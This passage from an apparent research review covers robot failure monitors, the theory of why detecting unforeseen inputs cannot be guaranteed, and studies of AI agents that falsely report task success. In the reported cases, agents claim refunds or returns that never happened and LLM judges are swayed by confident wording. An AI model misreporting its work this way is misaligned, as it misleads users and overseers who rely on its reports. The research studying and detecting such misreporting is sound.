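A failure monitor can do badly even on a familiar task if the surroundings change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on a Franka arm that placed objects such as cubes and markers in a bowl. They then changed the lighting, the clutter, the objects, the arm's starting position and the wording of the instructions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. With the VLA π0, SAFE averaged 0.41 across a wide range of thresholds, whereas a monitor that raised an alarm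 on every run would have scored 0.73.

That comparison is harsher on SAFE than it looks, because F1 gives no credit for correctly raising no alarm on successful runs, and about 58% of the test runs failed. But SAFE also did badly at practical thresholds. With a false-alarm target of 10%, its F1 score was 0.17, which implies that it caught only about one failure in ten. It did better with π0-FAST, scoring 0.63 at the same target.

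Rajaprakash and colleagues' remedy, SAFECAST, is to train and calibrate the monitor on extra runs in which the robot is deliberately disturbed. They added toys and markers to the scene, changed the background and reworded the instructions. For π0 at the 10% target, this raised F1 to 0.30, and the monitor caught roughly one failure in five. Using the extra runs only for training raised F1 to 0.45, and the monitor caught about one in three. Calibrating on disturbed runs may have made the monitor miss some failures, because successful runs also score higher in a cluttered scene, which raises the threshold.

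These results rest on few runs. For π0 on the real robot, the researchers had 14 successful calibration runs from undisturbed conditions and 9 from disturbed ones. SAFECAST helps only with changes that resemble those engineers thought to add. The researchers acknowledge that performance may still drop under other changes and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

### How early the warning comes

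An alarm is most useful before any damage is done, but it is often hard to say when a failure begins. For example, a robot may miss a grasp six times and succeed on the seventh. Gu and colleagues asked people to watch videos of failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. In one simulated test with π0-FAST, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after the first step.

An alarm this early probably reflects a difficult task or starting position, since hardly anything has happened yet. It can still be useful, because the robot could ask for help before it moves. However, this was one of the benchmarks where false alarms exceeded the target for new tasks, so the alarms may come early partly because the threshold was too low.

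Simulators can also make monitors look better than they are. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks, a run ends when the robot succeeds or time runs out, so failed runs are always the longest, and a monitor that only tracked elapsed time would look perfect. Gu and colleagues removed this advantage by scoring every run of a task up to the same moment.

Liu and colleagues compared several monitors on the same LIBERO runs, with 60 failures and 90 successes for π0 and 75 of each for OpenVLA. The table includes RND, a learned novelty score that is high for inputs unlike those in successful runs. Timing is the average gap between the first alarm and the start of the failure, as a share of the run's length, counting only failures that the monitor caught. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracies. All figures are averages over five false-alarm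 targets between 5% and 25%.

| Controller | Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | STAC | 94% | 78% | 8% before |
| π0 | RND | 84% | 9% | 4% after |
| π0 | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 2% after |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |
| OpenVLA | RND | 67% | 24% | 14% after |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5% after |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8% before |

STAC's early warnings are of little use here because it also flagged more than three-quarters of the successful runs. The test used only half of Sentinel, with a different type of controller and far fewer plans per step than the 256 in the original design, so it does not show how well the full system works.

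ReAP was the only monitor in the table that warned early without flagging most of the successful runs. Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so ReAP's average lead was about 43 steps with OpenVLA and 24 with π0. These leads are approximate because an AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, marked when each failure began. The comparison also puts SAFE at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues trained it with their rising labels. With its original labels, SAFE had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP on OpenVLA (0.80 against 0.77), though its alarms came very late.

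ReAP's 27% false-alarm rate looks tolerable only because half of the OpenVLA runs in this test failed. If only 1 run in 100 failed, about 3% of ReAP's alarms would be correct.

Liu and colleagues also tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot, using the VLA π0.5. The robot did 40 test runs of each of three tasks. The researchers recorded the alarms but didn't let them stop the robot, so every monitor could be compared on the same runs. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates, where SAFE reached 0.89. Only 10 of the 40 plate runs failed, so catching one more failure would raise a monitor's balanced accuracy by 0.05. The 0.01 gap between ReAP and SAFE is therefore too small to show that either is better.

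### Novelty and failure

Monitors that measure distance from the training data detect novelty, which is only a rough guide to failure. For example, a robot can succeed in a new kitchen and fail in a familiar one. Gu and colleagues argue that treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure is too restrictive for robots that people expect to handle new tasks.

A detector that only recognises novelty can still look good at predicting failure. Suppose a robot fails 10 of 100 runs in a familiar kitchen and 50 of 100 in a new one. A perfect novelty detector flags every run in the new kitchen and none in the familiar one, so it catches 50 of the 60 failures (83%) and wrongly flags 50 of the 140 successes (36%). Its balanced accuracy is 0.74, similar to some of the published results above. But it cannot tell which runs will fail within either kitchen, because it gives every run there the same answer.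 A fair test therefore has to check whether a monitor can separate successes from failures under the same conditions.

Images of successful and failed runs can also be very similar. When Liu and colleagues plotted the features that a general-purpose image network computed from their simulated runs, the features grouped mainly by task, with each task's successes and failures close together. After they trained ReAP's classifier on labelled failures, the late stages of failed runs from different tasks moved closer together. But on three tasks they had held out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy was only 0.68, against 0.66 for RND, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests. They had also set the thresholds using successful runs of those three tasks, which a robot facing something unforeseen would not have.

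Seligmann and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm if either a novelty score or a disagreement score crosses its threshold. They tested it on six real tasks, including stacking, kitchen and drawer tasks, with about 80 runs per controller and task. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more failures. A perfect monitor scores 1. With the controller X-VLA, disagreement scored 0.97 on a task with cups, compared with 0.78 for novelty, but novelty did better on a drawer task (0.90 against 0.83). The combination scored 0.93 on the cups and 0.91 on the drawer. With another controller, π0.5, the combination scored only 0.63 on the cups and 0.68 on the drawer, and neither score alone did much better.

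## Can detection of the unforeseen be guaranteed?

In Liu and colleagues' simulated robot tests, even the most sensitive monitor missed 6% of the failures, and it wrongly flagged most of the successful runs. Better features or more training runs would probably improve these results. Whether any improvement could guarantee detection is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on which unforeseen situations the guarantee has to cover.

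### The formal problem

Theorists usually study out-of-distribution detection rather than failure detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner whose training inputs come from one probability distribution, $D_{in}$. In use, most inputs still come from $D_{in}$, but a share $\alpha$ comes from a second distribution, $D_{out}$. Using only the training inputs, and without knowing $\alpha$, the learner has to produce a rule that accepts inputs from $D_{in}$ and rejects inputs from $D_{out}$.

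If every error counts equally, the rule's overall error rate, or risk, is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{in} + \alpha\,R_{out}$$

where $R_{in}$ is the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs and $R_{out}$ is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the rule wrongly accepts. With 1% unfamiliar inputs, 5% false alarms and 20% missed detections, the risk is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 5.2%.

Detection is learnable if some procedure, given enough training inputs, brings the risk as close as we like to the lowest risk of any available rule. The procedure must do this for every pair of distributions in a stated collection, because the true pair is unknown. Most of the theory is about how large that collection can be.

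### A blind spot on a line

Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that measures how strongly the ground reflects a laser pulse and reports it as a single number. On paving, the readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, although the sensor can register anything up to 3. The obvious detector accepts readings from 0 to 1 and rejects the rest. This detector makes no errors if floodwater always reads 2, but it misses every flood if floodwater always reads 0.62.

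Rejecting everything between 0.6 and 0.7 would catch that flood but give a 10% false-alarm rate. The engineers have never measured floodwater, so they have no reason to choose that stretch over another. If the detector accepts a share $v$ of the interval, its false-alarm rate is $1-v$. Its miss rate, averaged over all the places in the interval where the surprise could lie, is $v$, so its miss rate in the worst place is at least $v$. There, the two error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than a coin flip (50% false alarms and 50% misses). *GradPCA* (2025) states the general result: for any detector and any familiar distribution, there is some unfamiliar distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing.

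In this example, paving can also read 0.62, and nobody could separate two things that give the same reading. But detection cannot be guaranteed even when familiar and unforeseen readings never coincide, as Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. In their proof, the unforeseen readings fall inside a tiny gap between familiar ones. Suppose the gap is one millionth of a unit wide and the engineers have 1,000 training readings. Even if there were no gap, the chance that any of the 1,000 would land in that spot is only 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, the training data are the same with or without the gap, so any procedure produces the same detector for both. More data would reveal this gap but not a narrower one.

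Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that no procedure can keep its expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every pair of distributions that don't overlap. With 10% unfamiliar inputs, that bound is 9%, compared with a risk of 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

### When detection is learnable

Fang and colleagues start from a condition that has to hold before detection can be learnable at all:

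$$\min_h R(h) = (1-\alpha)\min_h R_{in}(h) + \alpha \min_h R_{out}(h)$$

(They use the infimum because rules may approach the lowest risk without reaching it.) The condition requires that a single rule be able to do both jobs as well as rules specialised for each. This fails when the two kinds of reading overlap. If floodwater readings are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.8, accepting everything produces no false alarms and rejecting everything produces no misses, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single rule can classify readings between 0.8 and 1 without errors, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the lowest possible risk is 10%.

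The best rule for that stretch also depends on how common floods are, and the training data contain no information about this. The robot should accept those readings if floods make up less than half of the inputs, and reject them otherwise. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detection can be learnable despite some overlap when the learner knows $\alpha$ beforehand. Even then, "learnable" means getting close to 10% rather than zero.

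From this condition, Fang and colleagues derive impossibility theorems. If the collection includes every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable with any family of rules that offers the learner a real choice. Their theorem for distributions that don't overlap uses the VC dimension, which measures a family's flexibility by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "accept readings below some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1. In ordinary learning, with examples of both kinds, a finite VC dimension is enough to guarantee success. Here, detection is still not learnable if the VC dimension is finite, each input is rejected by at least one rule in the family, and there is no limit on how many inputs the rules can accept. Similar theorems hold for ROC-AUC, so having to pick a threshold is not the only obstacle.

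They also find that, with standard fully connected networks of sufficient size and no overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but that offers little practical reassurance because the number of possible images is so large. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. A detector that accepted only images it had already seen would never miss an unforeseen input, but it would raise a false alarm on almost every new photograph.

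A more useful case limits how concentrated either distribution can be. Fang and colleagues require the density of a fifty-fifty mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs to stay between $1/b$ and $b$ for some constant $b$. With $b = 5$ on the robot's scale, unfamiliar readings must spread over at least 0.1 units, so they cannot all fall in a gap a millionth of a unit wide. Any stretch of 0.1 units without unfamiliar readings must also contain at least 4% of the familiar ones. If 1,000 training readings leave such a stretch empty, unfamiliar readings almost certainly occur there. The guarantee also requires that some rule in the family makes no errors and that the family isn't too flexible.

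### How many samples are enough

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two meanings of "enough training inputs". Under uniform learnability, engineers can work out in advance a number that is enough for every pair of distributions in the collection. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner always stops eventually, but nobody can say beforehand when, because the number depends on the distributions it faces.

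Their most practical result assumes that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. The learner accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training input and rejects the rest. Under this assumption it never accepts an unfamiliar input, so its only errors are false alarms. It can measure these on fresh familiar inputs and keep collecting data until they are rare enough. Conformal calibration also relies on the fact that familiar data are enough to estimate how often false alarms occur, but not how often unfamiliar inputs are missed.

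If the familiar inputs also fit within a known diameter $R$, the learner can calculate the number of samples in advance. The proof divides the space into at most $M = (2\sqrt{n}\,R/\tau)^n$ small boxes, where $n$ is the number of measurements, and shows that

$$N = \frac{M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\varepsilon}$$

samples keep the false-alarm rate below $\varepsilon$ with high probability. For the robot's single reading, with $R = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, there are 20 boxes and about 2,400 samples are enough. With ten measurements and the same settings, there are about 10^18 boxes and the formula gives roughly 9 × 10^20 samples. This is what the proof needs, not the least that any method could manage, and real data usually fill only a small part of the space. Still, learned controllers have far more than ten features, so a guarantee of this type is hard to use directly.

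The table lists what Garov and Chaudhuri found under several assumptions. A convex region has no dents or holes, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one density varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
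| No overlap, and a convex familiar region | Only with one measurement | Only with one measurement |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Only with one measurement |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough if a single rule can do both jobs well. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample uses a family with a VC dimension of 1.

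The smoothness result matters because Fang and colleagues had left open the question of when a detector can catch surprises that closely resemble familiar inputs. A smooth density can't jump from zero to a high value, so few familiar and unfamiliar inputs can lie right next to each other. We can't tell from the training data whether floods and paving behave this way.

Assuming that the familiar readings form a convex region can also cause the detector to miss unfamiliar situations. With one measurement, such as brightness, the detector accepts everything between the lowest and highest training readings. But if the robot has been trained on pale concrete and black asphalt, the familiar readings form two clusters. Brown floodwater might fall between them, in which case the detector would accept it as familiar.

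### Learning from elephants alone

In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues treat detection as learning a category from positive examples only. They quote the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who wrote in 1984 that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes, but that "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants".

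The robot might take two measurements of the ground, with a straight line on their graph separating safe ground from unsafe. Learning that line from examples of both is among the easiest tasks in machine learning. With only safe examples, no procedure can guarantee success, according to a criterion that Ben-David and colleagues take from earlier work. For example, the safe readings might lie around a circle. Each new safe reading then falls outside the polygon formed by the earlier ones, and a straight line could separate it from all of them. If the learner rejects such readings, it raises a false alarm for nearly every new safe reading. If it accepts them, it may also accept unsafe ground.

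Ben-David and colleagues' own theorem concerns learners that must choose their rule from a fixed family. For some families, a learner that chooses at random can succeed where no deterministic learner can. Any fixed choice may fail on the very case that arises. Choosing at random from a well-designed list of rules makes failure on any particular case unlikely, provided that the case doesn't depend on which rule was chosen.

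### What the theorems leave open

These impossibility results all concern the worst case, in which the surprise is whichever one would do the most damage given how the detector works. A hacker might look for such a surprise, but natural events such as floods aren't chosen to defeat the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that detectors work reasonably well in practice partly because real distributions are often well separated, and they propose studying average-case risk instead. That would help explain past successes, but calculating the average requires some idea of how likely each surprise is, which nobody has for unforeseen ones.

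Some real detectors fail because the network they rely on hasn't learned features that separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance between features could pick out dogs. Its ROC-AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Dogs and cats look different, but training had never required the network to tell them apart, and its features for the two overlapped heavily even though the images did not.

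Li and colleagues also tried keeping only the features most useful for detecting a particular kind of surprise, which raised the detector's ROC-AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. With one network, however, the features that worked best for new object classes made the detector worse at noticing unfamiliar textures and species. Li and colleagues argue that detection isn't fundamentally difficult and that current methods measure the wrong thing. Their argument is fair for dogs, which a better detector could catch, but it doesn't remove the theoretical limit. The need to choose features for each kind of surprise also fits Fang and colleagues' advice not to expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

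Engineers can also aim to detect only harmful surprises. *GradPCA* describes the practical aim as finding inputs on which the model is likely to fail. Narrowing the goal this way helps when the harm affects something the system can measure. It doesn't by itself remove the limits set by the theorems, because a harmful surprise could still look exactly like a harmless input.

The robot's wheel check is such a case. On ordinary ground, including wet leaves, the robot loses up to 15% of its wheel travel. If the engineers decide to care only about surprises that push the loss above 30%, each of these is at least 15 percentage points away from normal. Any threshold between 15% and 30% will then detect all of them, including the ones nobody has thought of, without false alarms, as long as the loss on ordinary ground stays below 15%.

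The theorems also assume that the detector judges each input separately. If floodwater always reads 0.62, one such reading is unremarkable, but twenty independent readings within a thousandth of each other would practically never come from ordinary paving. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying such batches, which some practical methods already use. The readings must be independent, because twenty readings from one paving slab would also be nearly identical. Labels on the training data can also carry information about what lies outside them, and *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes theoretical work on labels and unlabelled data.

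### Whether the limits bind people too

Garov and Chaudhuri's proof applies to any procedure, human or machine, that turns familiar examples into a rule for accepting and rejecting. Someone who had only ever encountered paving and had to judge the ground from a single number would have the same blind spot as the robot. So the theorems give no reason to think that people can guarantee detection where machines can't.

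People are rarely in that position, though. A pedestrian at the flooded dip has probably never seen water on this path, but she has seen plenty of baths, puddles and rivers, so the flood is a new combination of familiar things. Machine learning has a rough equivalent called outlier exposure, in which engineers also train the detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues report that it performs much better than methods without such examples, but they consider it a strong assumption that the examples will be available. Li and colleagues object that it still doesn't teach a network to recognise unfamiliarity in general. Both can be right, since the examples would help most with surprises that resemble them. Human experience has the same limitation but includes a much broader set of examples.

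A pedestrian can also hear the water, remember last night's rain or notice that other people are turning back. Each of these sources can separate cases that look identical to the others, so a reading of 0.62 on the reflection sensor is no longer ambiguous when combined with a splashing sound. But for a machine that learns from scratch, the number of training samples in Garov and Chaudhuri's bound grows very rapidly with each extra measurement. People seem to avoid much of this growth because they know, again from experience, which measurements matter.

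The pedestrian can also investigate, which is the advantage that differs most from the theorems' set-up, where the learner receives an input and must accept or reject it. She can put a stick in the water to measure its depth, which differs greatly between paving and a flood. A robot could do something similar by stopping at the edge and rolling forward a few centimetres. None of these advantages is in principle unique to humans. How well people use them under pressure is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in pilots, for example.

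Investigation takes time, which a lander in the middle of its descent does not have. It also usually starts with a suspicion. A pedestrian tests a puddle because she can see that it might be deep, but she would have no reason to test a solid-looking pavement with a hole beneath it. Routinely testing everything would avoid this problem, but a grocery delivery robot that probed every metre of its path would be very slow.

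## Do AI agents know when they have failed?

An AI agent combines a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. The model reads an instruction and writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next request. This loop usually ends when the model writes a final message, for example saying that it has cancelled a flight and refunded the customer.

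The model produces its final message in the same way as all its other text, by continuing what came before. No mechanism ensures that the message matches the airline's records, so it may report a refund even if the request failed. Someone has to check the records to find out whether the message is true.

The comparison often takes little work for an AI agent. The delivery robot would have to stop and probe a puddle, but an agent that has just requested a refund can look up the booking with one more request.

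### Comparing claims with records

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for an agent's claim that a task is done when the system's state shows it is not. In one example, an agent told an airline customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of this.

Advani first analysed 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. After each run, a program compared the system's final state with the state a correct solution would produce. By this test, 1,730 runs had failed. Advani sorted these by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" as claims of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as admissions of failure. The agent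 claimed success in about 36% of the failed runs and admitted failure in 44%, while the wording in the rest was ambiguous. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

The problem looks smaller from the customer's side. Agents falsely claimed success in 616 runs and actually succeeded in 8,146. If they also claimed success in every successful run, about 7% of their claims of success were false, though a customer can't tell which ones.

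The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. In the runs Advani inspected, this reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by setting. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect the state of the system. A customer who can check may discourage false claims or correct them before the conversation ends. Advani presents this only as a hypothesis, because the data include just one such setting, with 15 false successes.

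The second set of runs came from AppWorld, in which agents write code to do chores in email, payment, music and shopping apps. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. Of the 1,879 failed runs that remained, the agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

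This figure covers only agents that finish, report a result and sometimes admit failure. It excludes agents that stop halfway, which would lower the share, and designs that always report success, which would raise it. The models, which included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were also old by 2026, so the figure is a poor guide to newer agents.

Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks, compared with 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 requests on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. Many of the agents that falsely claimed success had only read data, for example by listing the user's favourite songs, and had changed nothing.

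A false claim can also cause trouble later if the agent learns from its own reports. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated household robot that had to swap a mug and a cube. Each agent ended a run by saving a report to a searchable memory for later runs. DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 swaps but reported success every time, so the memory recorded about 75 failures as successes. Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at this task as memories accumulated, and the researchers suspect that wrongly labelled runs were the reason. Claude 4 Sonnet reported no false successes, but it completed all 16 of its swaps, so we can't tell from this test how it reports failure.

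### Using a second model as a judge

Companies can't write a database check for every request, so they often have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench and scored them by ROC-AUC, the same measure used for the robot monitors. Here it measures how well a judge's failure scores separate false successes from real ones (0.5 is no better than guessing).

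The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification didn't help. The judges seemed to treat confident wording as evidence of success. They gave higher failure scores to agents that reported their failure than to agents that failed but reported success.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only the list of requests the agent had sent. GPT-4o got the best score, 0.54, when Advani's instructions included the hint that read-only requests can't complete a task that requires a change. With the same hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27, far worse than guessing.

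The AppWorld scores are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem, because the test compares false successes with honest failures, and all of those runs failed. A perfect judge of whether the task was done would give both groups equally high failure scores and so score 0.5. The test shows that judges could not pick out the failures that agents had misreported. The tau2-bench result is better evidence that judges miss failures.

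Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled tau2-bench runs. They look for words and word pairs that are more common in false successes. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge, and reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data.

According to Advani, staff who review the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes with a classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison favours the classifier, because the published precision figures imply that about 7% of its test runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half of all runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only about 21% of the false successes. The classifier also has a higher ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it is probably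 the better detector, but by a smaller margin than 72% to 13%.

Its advantage also depends on working in a familiar setting. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse, its ROC-AUC dropped to about 0.7. Between 50 and 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting mostly restored it, but there would be no labelled examples from a situation that nobody had foreseen.

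### When the website itself is wrong

An agent can also make a false claim because a tool has given it false information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes BreakingWeb, a test built from 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Agents did each task once on the normal site and once on an altered version. Some alterations, such as a decoy record, were there from the start, while others, such as a server error or a button that did not respond to clicks, took effect during the task. Each alteration left detectable signs and a way to finish the task. A program then checked the site's stored data, whatever the agent had reported.

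One task was to return an item bought on the test's Amazon site. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the order and submitted the return, but the researchers' software forged a reply with the code 200, which web servers use to signal success, and the server recorded no return. The agent declared the run finished at its fifth step. It could have seen that the return was missing if it had first opened the order's status. The same agent completed the task on the normal site.

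The agent had treated the website's reply as a measurement, but it was only another claim. The six main agents, which read web pages as text, encountered forged confirmations like this in 504 runs. About 70% of those runs failed, ranging from 62% to 94% across models.

Across all types of alteration, the share of tasks completed fell by 22.9 percentage points on average. Four of the six agents declared the task finished in 99–100% of their runs on altered sites, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. The table compares these figures with each agent's overall failure rate.

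| Agent | Runs declared finished | Failures among all runs | Failures among runs declared finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99–100% | 56% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99–100% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99–100% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 99–100% | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 65% | 68% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 65% | 72% | 58% |

The first four agents declared that they had finished in nearly every run, so the declaration is almost no help in judging whether they succeeded. The two Claude models were somewhat more likely to have succeeded when they declared that they had finished. This doesn't necessarily mean that they recognised their failures, since a run could also end without a declaration because the agent had used up its 40 steps or run out of time.

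An agent might also declare a run finished without claiming success, for example by explaining that it couldn't do the task. To separate such cases from claims of success, Yin and colleagues searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" and "confirmed". Depending on the agent, 34–77% of the failures they classified contained such a word, ended with a declared finish and lacked a required change. The search is crude, because it would also match "not saved", but it suggests that in many of these failures the agent wrongly claimed success.

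People had less trouble than the agents with the same sites. On their first attempt at a sample of 140 tasks, they completed 76% on the normal sites and 66% on the altered ones. On alterations that mainly tested whether someone would check the result, people's success rate fell by 10 points, while the six agents' rates fell by 25–39 points. So people do not always check either, but they seem to check more often or recover better when something looks odd.

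### How grading can reward guessing

Language models often state plausible falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models helps this behaviour persist. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score even when $p$ is 1%.

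They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. The test's instructions would state a confidence level $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering pays if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by $1-t$, which is positive, gives

$$p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t > 0$$

The two terms containing $pt$ cancel, which leaves $p - t > 0$, or

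$$p > t$$

The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the stated level, $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point when $t = 0.5$, 3 points when $t = 0.75$ (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3), and 9 points when $t = 0.9$. At $t = 0.75$, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

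Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance might still score below a fair answer containing a falsehood under its scoring guide. The nine include SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can repair software. An agent that reports it could not find the bug scores zero, the same as one that submits a useless repair and calls it finished. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

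The argument explains why an agent would submit doubtful work better than it explains why the agent would misreport the result. A guess may be right, but claiming success after a failed refund gains the agent nothing if the grader checks only the database. The claim can help if the grader is a language model that responds to confident wording. Advani's judges rated false successes as more complete than honest failures, so training an agent on such judges' scores could plausibly reward false claims. None of these studies tests whether that happens.

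Grading can't be the whole explanation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to an earlier stage of training, when models learn to predict text. Facts that appear only once or so in that text give a model no pattern to learn, so it makes errors even if all of the text is true. Developers' choices also matter. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, and Advani's figures of 13% and 79% come from models that face much the same public benchmarks.

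### Training an agent to predict its own success

An agent could also state its chance of success, so that a person or program could step in when it is low. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to do this, mostly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. At every step, the agent chose an action and rated its confidence, as a number, that the whole task would succeed.

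In the main experiment, the agent played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. It made six attempts at each training task, and the outcome of an attempt served as the label for all its steps. With $c$ for the stated confidence and $Y$ for the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), the core of the reward was

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward works out as

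$$E[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it disappears when $c = p$. The agent therefore earns the most by stating its true chance of success. An agent with a 20% chance of success earns 0.84 on average if it states 20% confidence, and 0.35 if it states 90%. The experiment also included small rewards for using the right format and for how the agent spread its confidence values.

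Hathidara measured calibration by the average gap between stated confidence and success rate. Over all steps, this gap fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 6% confidence at every step would have been almost perfectly calibrated, even though it could not tell successful attempts from failed ones.

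Training improved the agent's ability to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, though by less. Over the first three steps, ROC-AUC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share that belonged to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

An agent can score well on this measure either by recognising hard tasks or by noticing that one attempt at a task is going worse than another, so Hathidara then separated the two abilities. The gains in ALFWorld came from recognising hard tasks, which the agent could do from its first step, before seeing the result of any action. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, ROC-AUC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. That comparison used at most 20 tasks. In a second game, TextWorld,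 the agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones during the first three steps, but not over whole attempts.

An agent with this training could usefully hand over hard tasks before starting them. But an unforeseen problem may well arise in a task the agent normally does well, such as a routine return on a website that has just begun to lose requests. If the agent bases its confidence mainly on the difficulty of the task, it would remain confident despite the problem.

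### Measuring before claiming

A more direct remedy is to require a measurement before accepting the agent's claim. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, tested this in computer-aided design (CAD). Their agents followed written specifications to write code for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Software built each part as a digital solid and measured it exactly, so the researchers could check every stated dimension.

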